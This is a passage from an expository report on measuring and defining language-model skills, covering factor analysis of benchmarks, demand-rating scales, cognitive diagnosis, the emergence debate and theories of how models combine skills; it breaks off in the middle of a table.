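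They acknowledge that the narrow range of tests may have inflated the general factor. Nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Scores on a group of law and philosophy questions correlated at 0.98 with scores on a group of medical questions. Few people would call law and medicine the same skill, but factor analysis can barely separate them using these scores.

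### What a factor depends on

The factors found depend on which models are tested. If the researcher in the made-up example had tested only A and D, one of which is good at everything and the other bad at everything, a single factor would explain all the scores. The verbal and numerical abilities would still be separate, but neither model would have one without the other. An ability that every model has, or that every model lacks, produces no factor because the scores do not vary.

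Changing the tests has a similar effect. With equally weighted tests of reading, vocabulary and sums, the verbal factor explains two-thirds of the variation. With nine verbal tests and one of sums, it explains 90 per cent for the same models. Burnell and colleagues accept that their factors depend on the tasks. They suggest that if 27 tasks meant to cover many abilities yield only three factors, researchers may need new kinds of task.

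A general factor also does not show that a single ability lies behind the scores. In the made-up table, the verbal and numerical levels are uncorrelated. Yet when the researcher gives each test equal weight, the dimension that explains the most variation accounts for 61 per cent of it and has positive loadings on all four tests. This is because word problems need both abilities, so their scores correlate with those of the other three tests. Burnell and colleagues mention a similar explanation for why human abilities correlate, namely that complex tasks tend to need several at once.

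A factor is also not a mechanism, because factor analysis uses only test scores and cannot show whether a model memorized the answer to a multiplication problem or calculated it. Burnell and colleagues nevertheless suggest that models may share a "common underlying cognitive structure", and Ilić and Gignac suggest a shared efficiency in processing information. These are claims about how models work internally, and correlations between scores are weak evidence for them.

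Differences in training are a more ordinary explanation. A developer with more data and computing power usually produces a model that is better at law, medicine and arithmetic, even if the three have nothing in common inside the network. Ilić and Gignac found that the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters. They leave open whether the factor measures intelligence or only what the models have been taught.

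In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the research organisation Epoch AI asks whether the dominant dimension in benchmark scores is "deep", meaning that one underlying ability governs results on different tests, or "contingent", meaning that it might exist only because developers happen to improve many abilities at once. Epoch AI also found a second, much weaker dimension that seems to match what Anthropic, the developer of Claude, deliberately emphasizes. If developers' priorities can create one dimension, they could have helped create the larger one too.

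The best reply to the view that all scores simply rise with the amount of training is to find a change in training that improves one ability and not another. Burnell and colleagues found that models trained further to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). That view would struggle to explain this pattern, though the reasoning result again depends heavily on the two InstructGPT models. The pattern supports at least two dimensions but does not show what they are.

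### Rating the questions instead of the models

If factors change with the sample of models, one solution is to define the dimensions without using models. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues developed the 18 scales mentioned at the start of this report this way, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). *Nature* published a revised version under the same title in April 2026. Zhou and colleagues criticize factors for being "populational", noting that Burnell's group found three and Ilić and Gignac found mainly one within a short time of each other, and that each new generation of models could change the answer again.

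Eleven of the scales cover general capabilities adapted from human-written taxonomies, such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and modelling other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The remaining two measure things that make a question harder without requiring more ability. *Atypicality* is how unlikely a model is to have seen something similar in training, and *volume* is how long the task takes. Getting ten easy sums right takes no more skill with numbers than getting one right, but a model that gets each sum right 90 per cent of the time will get all ten right only about 35 per cent of the time.

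Two capabilities count as distinct if people can think of many tasks that need a high level of one but not of the other, even if models that are good at one also tend to be good at the other. This rule keeps scales on which current models do not differ, in case later models do. Zhou and colleagues point out that reasoning scales might have separated models poorly until 2024, and became informative when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. The drawback is that no test result could show that two of the scales measure the same skill.

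Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. As a rule of thumb, one person in 10 should be able to answer a level 2 question, one in 100 a level 3 question and one in 1,000 a level 4 question, though the researchers have not yet checked these proportions. A written guide describes each level and gives three example questions for it. The Sally–Anne test, which requires realizing that Sally will look for her marble where she left it and not where Anne moved it, might be at level 4 for modelling minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

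GPT-4o used these guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. Five of the researchers rated a sample by hand and settled their larger differences by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is usually good enough. This level of agreement still allows a typical gap of about one level on a six-level scale, so small differences in rating should not carry much weight.

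The ratings also show what benchmarks measure. By Zhou and colleagues' criteria, a benchmark meant to test an ability should have a wide range of demands on that scale and low demands on unrelated ones. None of the 20 benchmarks met both criteria well. MedCalcBench, which is meant to test medical calculation, varied mostly in how much attention it took to find the relevant details in a text. Treating each benchmark as a skill would therefore mislabel many skills.

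### From ratings to a profile

To find a model's level on, say, knowledge of natural science, Zhou and colleagues take the questions at each level of demand on that scale and leave out any with a higher demand on another scale. They then fit a curve to the model's success rate, which has roughly the form

P(success at level *d*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*s*(*d* − θ)))

Here θ is the model's ability, the difficulty level at which it succeeds half the time, and *s* is how quickly success falls as questions get harder. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had a θ of 4.3 for natural science. If *s* were 1, the model would answer 79 per cent of level 3 questions correctly and 33 per cent of level 5 questions.

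Llama answered 62 per cent of these questions correctly. If the test contained 500 copies of every level 5 question, its accuracy would fall below 40 per cent, but its estimated ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would be the same. This stability is an advantage over a benchmark score, but it requires questions with the same rating to be equally hard. A new benchmark with harder level 3 questions would lower the estimate.

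The 18 estimates also partly overlap. For each scale, the procedure removes questions that place a higher demand on another scale but keeps those with an equal demand. A question at level 3 for both natural science and logic counts towards both curves, so a model that is weak at logic will look weaker at science. For the strongest models, estimates above 5 are extrapolated because the collection has few very hard questions. The fitting procedure also adds an artificial data point, zero success at level 20, which has half the total weight.

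Comparing a model's profile with a question's demands explains why the model succeeds or fails. In an example from the 2025 paper, a system with four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low and its surplus on the third does not compensate.

DeepSeek trained a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate its larger reasoning model. The smaller model's levels for quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2. It got 90.5 per cent right on the school word problems of GSM8K, whose demands on those scales are typically 2, 1 and 0. It got only 13.3 per cent right on the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems with demands around 4 and sometimes 5. The score may be this low, even though the model's levels are above 4, because a problem can be near its limit on several scales at once.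 If the model had an even chance of meeting each of three demands, independently, it would succeed one time in eight.

Across 15 models, knowledge depended mainly on model size, while models trained to reason at length did better on quantitative and logical reasoning, picking out relevant information and modelling minds. Even a distilled model with 7 billion parameters showed these gains. This is better evidence that knowledge and reasoning can vary separately than Burnell and colleagues had, because theirs depended on two models.

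### Predicting success on new questions

Zhou and colleagues test their scales mainly by prediction. For each model, they trained a simple program to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would answer correctly. They scored the program by the chance that it gave a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. This chance is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

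On new questions from familiar tasks, the average was 0.84, about the same as for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had read the questions themselves. On tasks missing from the program's training data, it was 0.81, compared with 0.79 for the Llama model. On whole benchmarks missing from that data, it fell to 0.75, and the Llama model's average fell further. The ratings also gave better probabilities. On familiar tasks, their predicted success rates differed from the actual rates by an average of 1 percentage point, compared with 4 for the Llama model.

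So 19 numbers, the 18 ratings and a measure of how easily one could guess the answer, capture much of what makes a question hard for a model, even when the subject changes. This supports the ratings more than the abilities, because the program learns directly which combinations of demands a model tends to fail on and never uses the model's profile of 18 levels. It could work well even if no model had 18 separate abilities.

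Zhou and colleagues add in their supplement that earlier factor analyses could make only rough, qualitative predictions for new tasks, because someone first had to guess which factors a task would involve. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the rating scales to choose smaller sets of test questions, which reduces the computing needed to evaluate a model.

The scales do not fully settle what makes something one skill. They can show that a model's quantitative reasoning is at level 2, but not whether the model has trouble with carrying or with fractions, which a developer would need to know to fix the problem.

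### Keeping a list of skills

Cognitive diagnosis, an approach from educational testing that Jo and Wilson describe, also starts from scores but keeps skills discrete. Researchers use a table of questions and skills, called the *Q-matrix*, to look for the set of skills that best explains each test-taker's answers. Unlike factors, these skills are defined before anyone sees a score.

*From Scores to Skills* (2025) applies the method to financial language models. Experts decide which concepts each question requires, and the analysis gives each model a 1 for every concept it has mastered and a 0 for every concept it has not. *Curriculum Brain* (2026), a paper on education, traces the Q-matrix to work by Tatsuoka in 1983 and argues that building the table by hand has always been the main obstacle to using these methods widely. Building it is even harder with thousands of questions from changing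 benchmarks, as *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues.

Arda and colleagues avoided this problem by having GPT-4o mini fill in the table for their 100 skills. They first tried giving each question only its main skill, but this left too little information to estimate the models' skills reliably, so they used all the skills it had named. Even then, 36 of the 100 skills applied to fewer than ten questions, although the average skill applied to about 139. A model that answers six out of nine questions correctly scores 67 per cent with a standard error of 16 points, so comparing two models on those skills means little.

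A Q-matrix represents difficulty less naturally than a continuous scale does. Both 3 × 17 and 348 × 917 require multiplication, so a Q-matrix with a single multiplication column gives them the same entry, and the model doesn't distinguish them unless the researcher adds a column for long multiplication or lets the chance of a slip vary between problems. A continuous scale assigns the two problems different levels of demand.

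Suppose a table has columns for multiplication and for writing numbers in words, and a model answers three questions. It works out 3 × 17 in digits and writes 51 in words, both correctly, but gets the pens question, which needs both skills, wrong. Assume, as before, a slip rate of 10 per cent and a guess rate of 20 per cent, and that all four combinations of skills are equally likely to begin with. The probabilities are then as follows:

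| Skills the model has | Probability of these three answers | Probability after seeing them |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 | 20% |
| Multiplication only | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.144 | 36% |
| Number words only | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.144 | 36% |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 | 8% |

The model's failure on the pens question lowers the probability that it can multiply from 82 to 56 per cent. The method can attribute the failure only to a missing skill or a slip, because the table has no entry for a model that has both skills but cannot use them together. The researcher could add a column for combining the two, but only questions that already need both skills could test it.

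## Are skills acquired all at once?

The continuous scales in the last section measure how much of an ability a model has, whereas in Michaud and colleagues' theory a model has either learned a quantum or it hasn't. An ability that comes in degrees should improve gradually and an indivisible one should arrive suddenly, but the shape of a learning curve also depends on which skill the researcher plots. The same models can produce a jump, a staircase or a smooth rise.

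### How the inventory shapes the curve

A model might get credit for a ten-step task, such as a long multiplication, only when every step is right. If errors at different steps are independent, its accuracy on the whole task is its accuracy on one step raised to the tenth power. The table shows four hypothetical models, each larger than the last.

| Model | Accuracy on one step | Loss on one step | Accuracy on the whole task |
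|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.22 | 11% |
| B | 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| C | 95% | 0.05 | 60% |
| D | 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

The models go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding if the inventory lists the ten-step task as a skill, but only from good to very good if it lists the single step. With a pass mark of 80 per cent, model A already has the single-step skill, but only model D has the ten-step skill. The whole-task curve looks flat below model A. A model that gets half of its steps right solves about one task in a thousand, so it would score zero on a test of 100 tasks about nine times out of ten, and its progress on the steps would not show.

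The jump in the whole-task curve still matters in practice, because a shopkeeper who needs the total to be right has little use for model A. But the jump is not evidence that the models learned anything suddenly. The jump also depends on the errors being independent. If model A failed every step on one question in five and made no errors on the rest, it would score 80 per cent on both steps and whole tasks.

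Pooling has a different effect. Suppose "addition" covers sums without a carry and sums with one, and models learn each kind all at once, the first at 100 million parameters and the second at 10 billion. If we ignore lucky guesses, the scores on two tests would be as follows.

| Parameters | Sums without a carry | Sums with a carry | Test with 70% of sums without a carry | Test with 30% of sums without a carry |
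|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 million | 100% | 0% | 70% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 100% | 0% | 70% | 30% |
| 10 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Scores on both tests rise in steps, but with a pass mark of 60 per cent, addition emerges at 100 million parameters on one test and at 10 billion on the other. The models and the two subskills are the same. The tests differ only in the proportion of each kind of sum, which the person who wrote the test may never have thought about.

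A skill made up of many subskills can appear to improve smoothly even if a model learns each subskill all at once. For example, there are 100 products of two single digits, from 0 × 0 to 9 × 9. Suppose a model memorizes each one all at once, and the sizes at which this happens are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1 million and 10 billion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size then adds 25 products, so the score on the multiplication tables rises from 0 to 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent. Each new product adds one point, which is too small a jump to notice on a test of 400 questions, where chance alone moves a score near 50 per cent by about 2.5 points. The curve could look exactly the same if models instead improved gradually on all 100 products together.

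### The argument over emergence

Wei, Tay and colleagues started the modern debate in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. For tasks posed with a few worked examples in the prompt, performance had to stay at the level of guessing up to some scale and then rise well above it. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), the 2022 paper documented more than 100 such abilities, including arithmetic, which appeared at about 13 billion parameters.

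Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the sharp rises might come from the scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their argument that measures such as accuracy or an exact match with the right answer jump, while the loss on the same outputs improves smoothly and predictably with scale. In the ten-step task, for example, whole-task accuracy jumps while the loss on each step falls modestly with each increase in scale.

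This explains a lot, but not everything. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) points out that, by Schaeffer's own count, 8 per cent of the datasets with the sharpest improvements in BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, remain emergent.

Replacing accuracy with loss removes the effect of the threshold, but an average loss over many questions, such as those in the multiplication tables, can still hide a separate jump on each question. Neither a smooth average loss nor a jump in accuracy is therefore enough to show whether a skill was learned gradually or all at once. To find out, a researcher has to follow the loss on individual predictions, preferably in more than one training run.

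### Following one prediction at a time

Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss on about 10 million individual tokens for Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. In the simplest version of their theory, a prediction has a high loss if the network lacks the quantum for it and a low loss otherwise. The distribution of losses should then have two peaks, and scaling up the model should move tokens from the high-loss peak to the low-loss one. The actual distribution had a single peak near zero, which grew with model size, and a long spread of higher losses.

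This counts against only the simplest version. Tokens differ in how predictable they are. After "The capital of Peru is", one word is nearly certain, but after "She bought a" there are hundreds of reasonable continuations, so even a perfect model would have a high loss. If each token has its own high and low levels, the two peaks blur into one spread. The way a given token's loss changes with scale matters more, and for most tokens the loss fell at several model sizes. Michaud and colleagues found some tokens whose loss dropped at a single size, but they chose these as extreme cases.

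They also warned that such drops might be noise, because they had trained only one model of each size. They suggested training several models of each size from different *random seeds*, which are numbers that fix the random choices in training, such as the network's initial parameters. If the loss averaged over the seeds fell smoothly, the apparent jumps in single runs would be due to chance.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked individual predictions through the training of Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. In their main example, the prompt contains a string of digits followed by the same string without its last digit, and the model has to supply that digit. They counted the skill as present when the right digit was the model's most probable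 next token.

That criterion is a threshold, so by itself it would create a jump. But they also plotted the probability of the right digit, which is continuous. It stayed very low for much of training and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. The checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the rise took less than 1 per cent of the training, though it could still have been gradual within those 1,000 steps.

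The jump came at different times in different runs, and earlier on average in larger models. At 160 million parameters and above, all ten runs made the jump before training ended, but at smaller sizes some never did. Baherwani and colleagues found similar jumps for repeating a word seen earlier, continuing a numbered list, and identifying which of two people in a sentence is receiving something.

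Baherwani and colleagues traced the jumps to *attention*, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier tokens feed into each prediction. A transformer has many attention heads, each with its own pattern of where to look. For the repeated string, one head learned to look at the previous token and another to look at the token to be copied. When they took the patterns of the 16 most influential heads from the checkpoint after the jump and imposed them on the checkpoint before it, most of the later ability appeared early. Imposing fewer heads' patterns gave a smaller gain. This is better evidence of a real change inside the network than a learning curve, because it predicts the effect of an intervention.

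A sudden jump is weaker evidence for a single indivisible skill. Baherwani and colleagues worked with one prompt at a time because different prompts for the same copying task jumped at different points in training. In the 410-million-parameter models, two copying prompts shared on average 6 of their 16 most influential heads, whereas random choice would give between one and two. In one of the seven runs compared, the prompts shared only two. The researchers suggest that a network may learn how to copy all at once but learn when to copy separately for different prompts. So if the inventory lists copying as one skill, a model acquires it gradually as it starts to succeed on more prompts, but it acquires the narrower skill of copying a particular kind of string in a jump.

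### Training the same model many times

Averaging over seeds, as Michaud and colleagues suggested, is a poor test of whether learning is sudden. Suppose that a training run either succeeds at a task and gets 90 per cent of answers right, or fails and gets 5 per cent. Suppose also that the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 10, 30, 70 and 90 per cent. The average accuracy over many runs would rise smoothly, from 13.5 to 30.5, 64.5 and 81.5 per cent, although no run scored anywhere near 30 or 65. The most common scores would be 5, 5, 90 and 90 per cent, which is a jump. A researcher therefore has to look at how scores are distributed across runs.

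Zhao and colleagues studied these distributions by training small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and testing them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that did badly. As the models grew, the share of runs that scored above 20 per cent rose gradually, and so did the average accuracy of those runs. A team that trained one model of each size could see accuracy jump suddenly or rise steadily, depending on which runs it got. Zhao and colleagues found examples of both on a counting task.

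Here too, the clusters might have come from the scoring, since a sum counted as right only if every digit was right. Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced accuracy with the highest loss on any single digit, which varies continuously, and still found two clusters.

They conclude that each model "firmly either *knows* or *does not know*" a concept, and that scale changes the odds of learning it. Their data do not fully support this. In the addition task, accuracy among the successful runs rose with model size, so success came in degrees. The results of another experiment were even less clear-cut. They trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and a cruder rule based on word order. On test sentences where the two rules give different answers, a model that follows the correct rule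 scores 100 per cent and one that follows the cruder rule scores 0.

With six layers, most runs scored 100 and some scored 0. With three layers, the runs clustered around 70. Zhao and colleagues read this as a sign that the smaller networks lacked the capacity for either rule. If they are right, a score of 70 reflects a stable intermediate state, which an inventory that marks the rule only as present or absent cannot record. The runs that scored 0 are also a problem for such an inventory, because they had learned a rule and applied it consistently. They lack a skill only if the inventory lists the correct rule and omits the other.

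Model size still matters, and the averages hide a minimum size below which no run succeeded. Single-layer models of any width perfectly added numbers of the lengths they had trained on, but none could add longer ones. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, which Zhao and colleagues call the minimum capacity for the skill. This is well below the size at which most runs succeed. Someone forecasting when a skill will emerge may therefore want either the smallest size at which some run could learn it or the size at which a typical run will, and these can be far apart.

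### Learning to answer with a letter

In multiple-choice tests, a smooth loss curve can make progress on one skill look like progress on another. Suppose a question has four answers, labelled A to D, and C is correct. At first the model has not learned to reply with a letter, so it assigns 1 per cent probability to each letter and the rest to other text. Later it has learned the format but not the subject, and assigns 25 per cent to each letter. Finally it knows the answer, and assigns 70 per cent to C and 10 per cent to each of the others.

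The loss on C falls from 4.6 to 1.4 and then to 0.36. About three-quarters of the fall happens before the model can tell C from A, while it is only learning how exams work. On a history exam, this steady fall in loss could be mistaken for growing knowledge of history that the flat accuracy score fails to show. Changes in accuracy also depend on the scoring method. If the scorer takes whichever of the four letters has the highest probability, accuracy stays at chance until the model knows the answer, but if the model writes freely, accuracy rises from 0 to 25 per cent when it learns the format and rises again when it learns the subject.

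Zhao and colleagues found this staircase in an experiment with MMLU, the set of exam questions from the last section. They took a trained model with 500 million parameters, Qwen2.5-0.5B, scrambled its last attention layer and its output layer, and trained it again on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture, which took less computation than 80 full training runs. When MMLU made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most models scored close to zero because they did not reply with a valid letter. At 10 per cent, the runs split into a cluster near zero and a cluster at 25 per cent or above. Above 20 per cent, all 80 runs scored around 25 per cent or better. A model three times as large reached this level in every run when MMLU made up 10 per cent of the mixture.

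The loss on the right answers also split into clusters at 10 per cent, and in a statistical test for more than one peak, the odds of such a pattern arising by chance were below 1 in 1,000. The average loss on ordinary text had a single smooth peak across the same number of runs, so random variation in training does not produce clusters in every measure.

The change is still sudden under a continuous measure, but most of it consists of learning to answer in the required form. If the inventory has one entry for knowledge of exam subjects, that knowledge seems to emerge suddenly. If it has separate entries for the format and the subjects, the jump from 0 to 25 comes from learning the format, and the experiment provides much less evidence about how the subjects are learned. The researchers also damaged models that had already learned MMLU's subjects and format, and relearning a skill may be more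 abrupt than learning it for the first time.

### Progress before the loss moves

In the clearest cases of sudden learning, the network improves internally before its answers do. One example is parity, which Michaud and colleagues used as a model of an indivisible skill. The loss on parity stays flat before it drops. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) introduced a measure of how closely a network's parameters resemble a solution to the parity problem. This measure improved continuously during training, including the long period when the network's answers did not improve.

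Even in the task that best fits the theory of quanta, the network's parameters approach the solution gradually, and only its answers change suddenly. Minniti and colleagues define a quantum as a computation that a network acquires in one coordinated change, which allows for this because such a change can take time. But whether the network had half of a parity skill halfway through the plateau depends on whether one looks at its answers or its parameters.

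Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, looked for the same kind of progress in activations, where it is easier to tell what the network has learned. They trained transformers on ten standard computer science problems, including adding binary numbers and finding a route through a network of points. In six of the ten, the loss barely changed over a wide range of training compute, then fell quickly as compute increased further. They measured loss and chose the best model size for each amount of compute, so neither an all-or-nothing score nor a badly chosen model size explains the drop.

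They then checked whether the network computed the intermediate results of a textbook method, such as the carry in addition. They trained a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of a model's activations, to tell whether there was a carry at a given position. Probes could detect the carries for the early digits while the loss was still flat. Naidu and colleagues call such features "quiet" because the network has them before they noticeably reduce the loss. They call features that appear during or after the drop "loud".

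To test whether the model uses the carry, researchers changed its activations just enough to leave the probe undecided between carry and no carry. In 16-bit addition, this raised the loss from almost nothing to 0.03, while a similar change in a random direction hardly affected it. The model could still add quite well, since a loss of 0.03 is equivalent to always giving the right bit a probability of 97 per cent. Removing another quiet feature, the next bit of the first number, had no effect on 16-bit addition but raised the loss on 32-bit addition to 0.79, where the model did little better than guess at random.

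The researchers removed the carries from a model that had already learned to add, so the experiment shows that the finished network uses something like the carry, but not that it built its final method from the quiet version it had during the plateau. Many quiet features became harder to read again after the drop, and Naidu and colleagues suggest that the networks may have switched to other representations. A carry in binary addition also depends only on whether a weighted sum of the earlier bits is large enough, so a linear probe may succeed as soon as the activations bring those bits together, before the network has computed the carry. The comparison with an untrained network of the same design reduces this worry but does not remove it.

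If the quiet carries are what they seem to be, when the network learned to carry depends on what counts as having the skill. A probe dates it to the plateau, and a test of the network's answers dates it to the drop. The later date is right under Harding and Sharadin's definition, by which a model has a skill if it would reliably succeed when it tried. Someone monitoring a model for dangerous abilities might still prefer the earlier date, since the parts of a skill could be in place well before any test of its answers detects it. Kangaslahti and colleagues search for hidden breakthroughs for a similar reason, but they look at changes in loss instead of activations.

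The length of the problem also affects how sudden the drop is. One of Naidu and colleagues' tasks was to find the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. With eight numbers, the loss had no separate slow and fast phases, which appeared only as the lists grew longer. Baherwani and colleagues saw the same pattern with *cellular automata*, rows of coloured cells in which a fixed rule determines each cell's next colour from its own colour and its neighbours'. The loss fell smoothly for short rows, but for longer ones it stayed flat and then dropped. With 512 cells, the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. The kind of rule was the same throughout, though longer rows also meant fewer separate examples in each training step. Steering the models' attention towards the right cells removed the plateau even with 512 cells.

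It is hard to treat suddenness as a property of a skill, because a network can learn the same rule smoothly in a short row and abruptly in a long one. The difference seems to come from how hard it is to find the few tokens that matter, which depends on the problem's length and the network's design as much as on the rule.

### Whether the polygenic defence can fail

Michaud and colleagues explain gradual learning curves by proposing that the predictions are polygenic, so the loss falls a little each time the network learns one of the quanta involved. The multiplication tables show that many small jumps can add up to a smooth curve. The problem, again, is that the theory can account for sharp and smooth curves equally well. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that their division into monogenic and polygenic predictions assumes that the theory is true, so the division cannot be evidence for it.

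The defence becomes testable if its supporters say in advance how many quanta a prediction uses, or at least how many would be too many. One way to test it is to train the same model from different seeds. Baherwani and colleagues found that the time of a jump varies widely between runs. If a token's loss falls through several such jumps, then partway through training some runs will have made more of them than others, and the token's loss should differ between runs.

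Suppose that the loss on a token falls by 3 in the course of training, which is what happens when its probability goes from 3 to 60 per cent. Suppose also that the fall consists of *m* equal jumps, and that at some checkpoint each run has made each jump with a probability of one-half, independently of the others. The standard deviation of the loss across runs is then

3 × 0.5 / √m

With one quantum, the typical spread between runs is 1.5, and the runs form two clusters. With four quanta, the spread is 0.75, and the runs cluster at five levels of loss. With 100 quanta, it is only 0.15, and no clusters are visible. Unequal jumps and other differences between runs increase the spread for a given number of quanta, so an observed spread sets a minimum on that number. If the runs differed by 0.15 on a token whose loss had fallen halfway, predicting that token would need at least 100 quanta. Few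 people would accept that writing the word "fifty" takes 100 separate skills, and a theory that needed so many for ordinary words would in effect be describing gradual learning.

A defender could argue that every run learns a token's quanta at the same points in training, so the runs would agree closely even with few quanta. Each run would then show a visible drop at the same point for each quantum, and a researcher could look for these drops. If the runs were instead smooth individually and almost identical to each other, the defender could explain them only by assuming very large numbers of tiny quanta.

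Small artificial tasks allow a stricter test. Baherwani and colleagues' cellular automata used four colours and 256 possible rules, each of which assigned a new colour to every combination of three neighbouring cells. That makes 64 combinations for each rule and 16,384 in all. If the smooth learning on short rows consists of many jumps, the natural place to look for them is the loss on each single combination. If those curves were also smooth, even with frequent checkpoints, anyone defending the view that skills are acquired all at once would have to divide a single entry in a rule's table into still smaller skills.

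Either result would show that the first of Michaud and colleagues' claims, that a network has either learned a quantum or not, is false for some of what networks learn. Some skills may still be acquired all at once, and the Pythia models do seem to learn to copy a repeated string abruptly, at least for a given prompt. The test on ordinary text would take fairly little compute for small models, since the ten training runs at each size of Pythia already exist, with 154 checkpoints from each.

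## Do composite abilities break down into component skills?

A model that can multiply and can write numbers in words should be able to answer the pens question. If abilities generally break down like this, a short list of skills covers a very wide range of tasks, and a developer who has tested the skills has little need to test their combinations. Two theories of how networks might learn to combine skills start from different assumptions about how skills occur in training text.

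### Skills mixed at random

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argued that models become competent at combinations of skills soon after they become competent at the individual skills. They took the scaling laws as given and worked out what a falling loss implies about skills, without analysing training itself.

Their theory starts with a *skill graph*, a diagram with skills on one side and pieces of text on the other. A line joins a skill to a text if understanding the text requires that skill. For example, to understand Terry Winograd's sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," a reader has to work out who "they" are, understand "because," and know something about councils and demonstrations. The theory assumes that an unknown process picks *k* skills at random, independently of one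 another, and produces a text that requires all of them.

Another unknown process adds multiple-choice questions that test understanding, such as who feared violence. A person is certain of the answer, so the best possible loss is 0. A model that gives each group a probability of 50 per cent has a loss of 0.69, all of it avoidable. Arora and Goyal connect the scaling law to skills by assuming that the average loss on such questions closely tracks the model's excess loss on ordinary text. A model's competence on a skill is 1 minus its average error on the texts that need the skill. Its competence on a combination of skills is calculated the same way, using texts that need all of them. A wrong answer counts against every skill a text requires, so the theory does not need an account of which skill was at fault or what combining skills consists of.

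If a model makes mistakes on 5 per cent of texts, the mistakes could still be concentrated on a few skills. The theory has to allow for the worst case, because nobody knows how the mistakes depend on the skills. Random mixing limits the damage. To give a fifth of all skills a high error rate, the mistakes would have to fall on texts that happen to need several of those skills at once, and random drawing produces only so many such texts. If a share θ of texts contains mistakes, at least 1 − α of the skills have mistakes in at most βθ of their texts whenever

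k × θ × D > H(θ)

Here H(θ) = −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ), which reflects how many ways there are to choose the texts with mistakes. The term D = αβ log β + (1 − αβ) log((1 − αβ)/(1 − α)) reflects how unlikely any one choice is to concentrate so heavily on the same skills. With eight skills per text and mistakes in 5 per cent of texts, at least 80 per cent of skills have mistakes in no more than about 17 per cent of their texts. With 16 skills per text, the 17 per cent falls to about 13 per cent.

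Arora and Goyal extend the result to pairs of skills by joining the texts two at a time. Each double text needs 2*k* random skills, which they treat as *k* random pairs, so the same formula applies with pairs in place of skills. But a double text counts as mistaken if either half is, which doubles θ. The loss therefore has to halve for the formula to guarantee for pairs what it did for single skills. By the Chinchilla scaling law, ten times the parameters and data roughly halve the excess loss. After a tenfold increase, a model should be as good at pairs as it was at single skills, and after a thousandfold increase, as good at combinations of eight.

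In one illustration of the theory, there are 10,000 skills, and a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at most of them. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens should then be good at most combinations of eight skills. There are about 2.5 × 10^27 such combinations. Even if every token in the larger training set introduced a new combination, the model would have seen only about one in 250 trillion of them. If the theory is right, the model must be able to combine skills that it has never seen together.

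Arora and Goyal assume only that a true list of skills exists, that it is much shorter than the collection of texts, and that its skills mix at random. They do not need to know what the skills are. But random mixing rules out overlapping entries, such as the statistical syllogism and the fallacy of accident in Skill-Mix, because they cannot occur independently. Real texts do not mix skills at random either. Arora and Goyal allow for several clusters of text, such as mathematics and newspapers, that each mix skills in their own way, but the guarantee then applies only within a cluster, so it doesn't cover a combination that no cluster would produce.

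### Skills that have to meet first

Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, assume the opposite, that a model can combine two skills only after they have occurred together in training text. In their account, a model learns concepts from texts and acquires skills from concepts. It can learn a concept from a text only if it already knows every other concept in that text. Skills are arranged in levels, and to acquire one, the model needs all its prerequisite skills from the level below and at least one concept associated with the skill.

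Two skills at the same level become linked when the model has the prerequisites of both and enough different pairs of their concepts have appeared together in training texts. Higher levels need more such pairs. The model can then combine any two skills joined by a chain of links. If the training texts have combined French with law often enough, and law with arithmetic, the model can combine French with arithmetic.

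In a network of randomly placed links, chains stay short until skills have an average of one link each. Beyond that point a single giant group forms, in which every skill connects to every other. If *c* is the average number of links per skill, the share γ of skills in this group satisfies

γ = 1 − e^(−cγ)

A model can do a task that needs *m* skills if all of them are in the group, so its accuracy is at least about γ^*m*. For tasks that need two or five skills, the formula gives these minimum accuracies:

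| Average links per skill | Skills in the giant group | Task with two skills | Task with five skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
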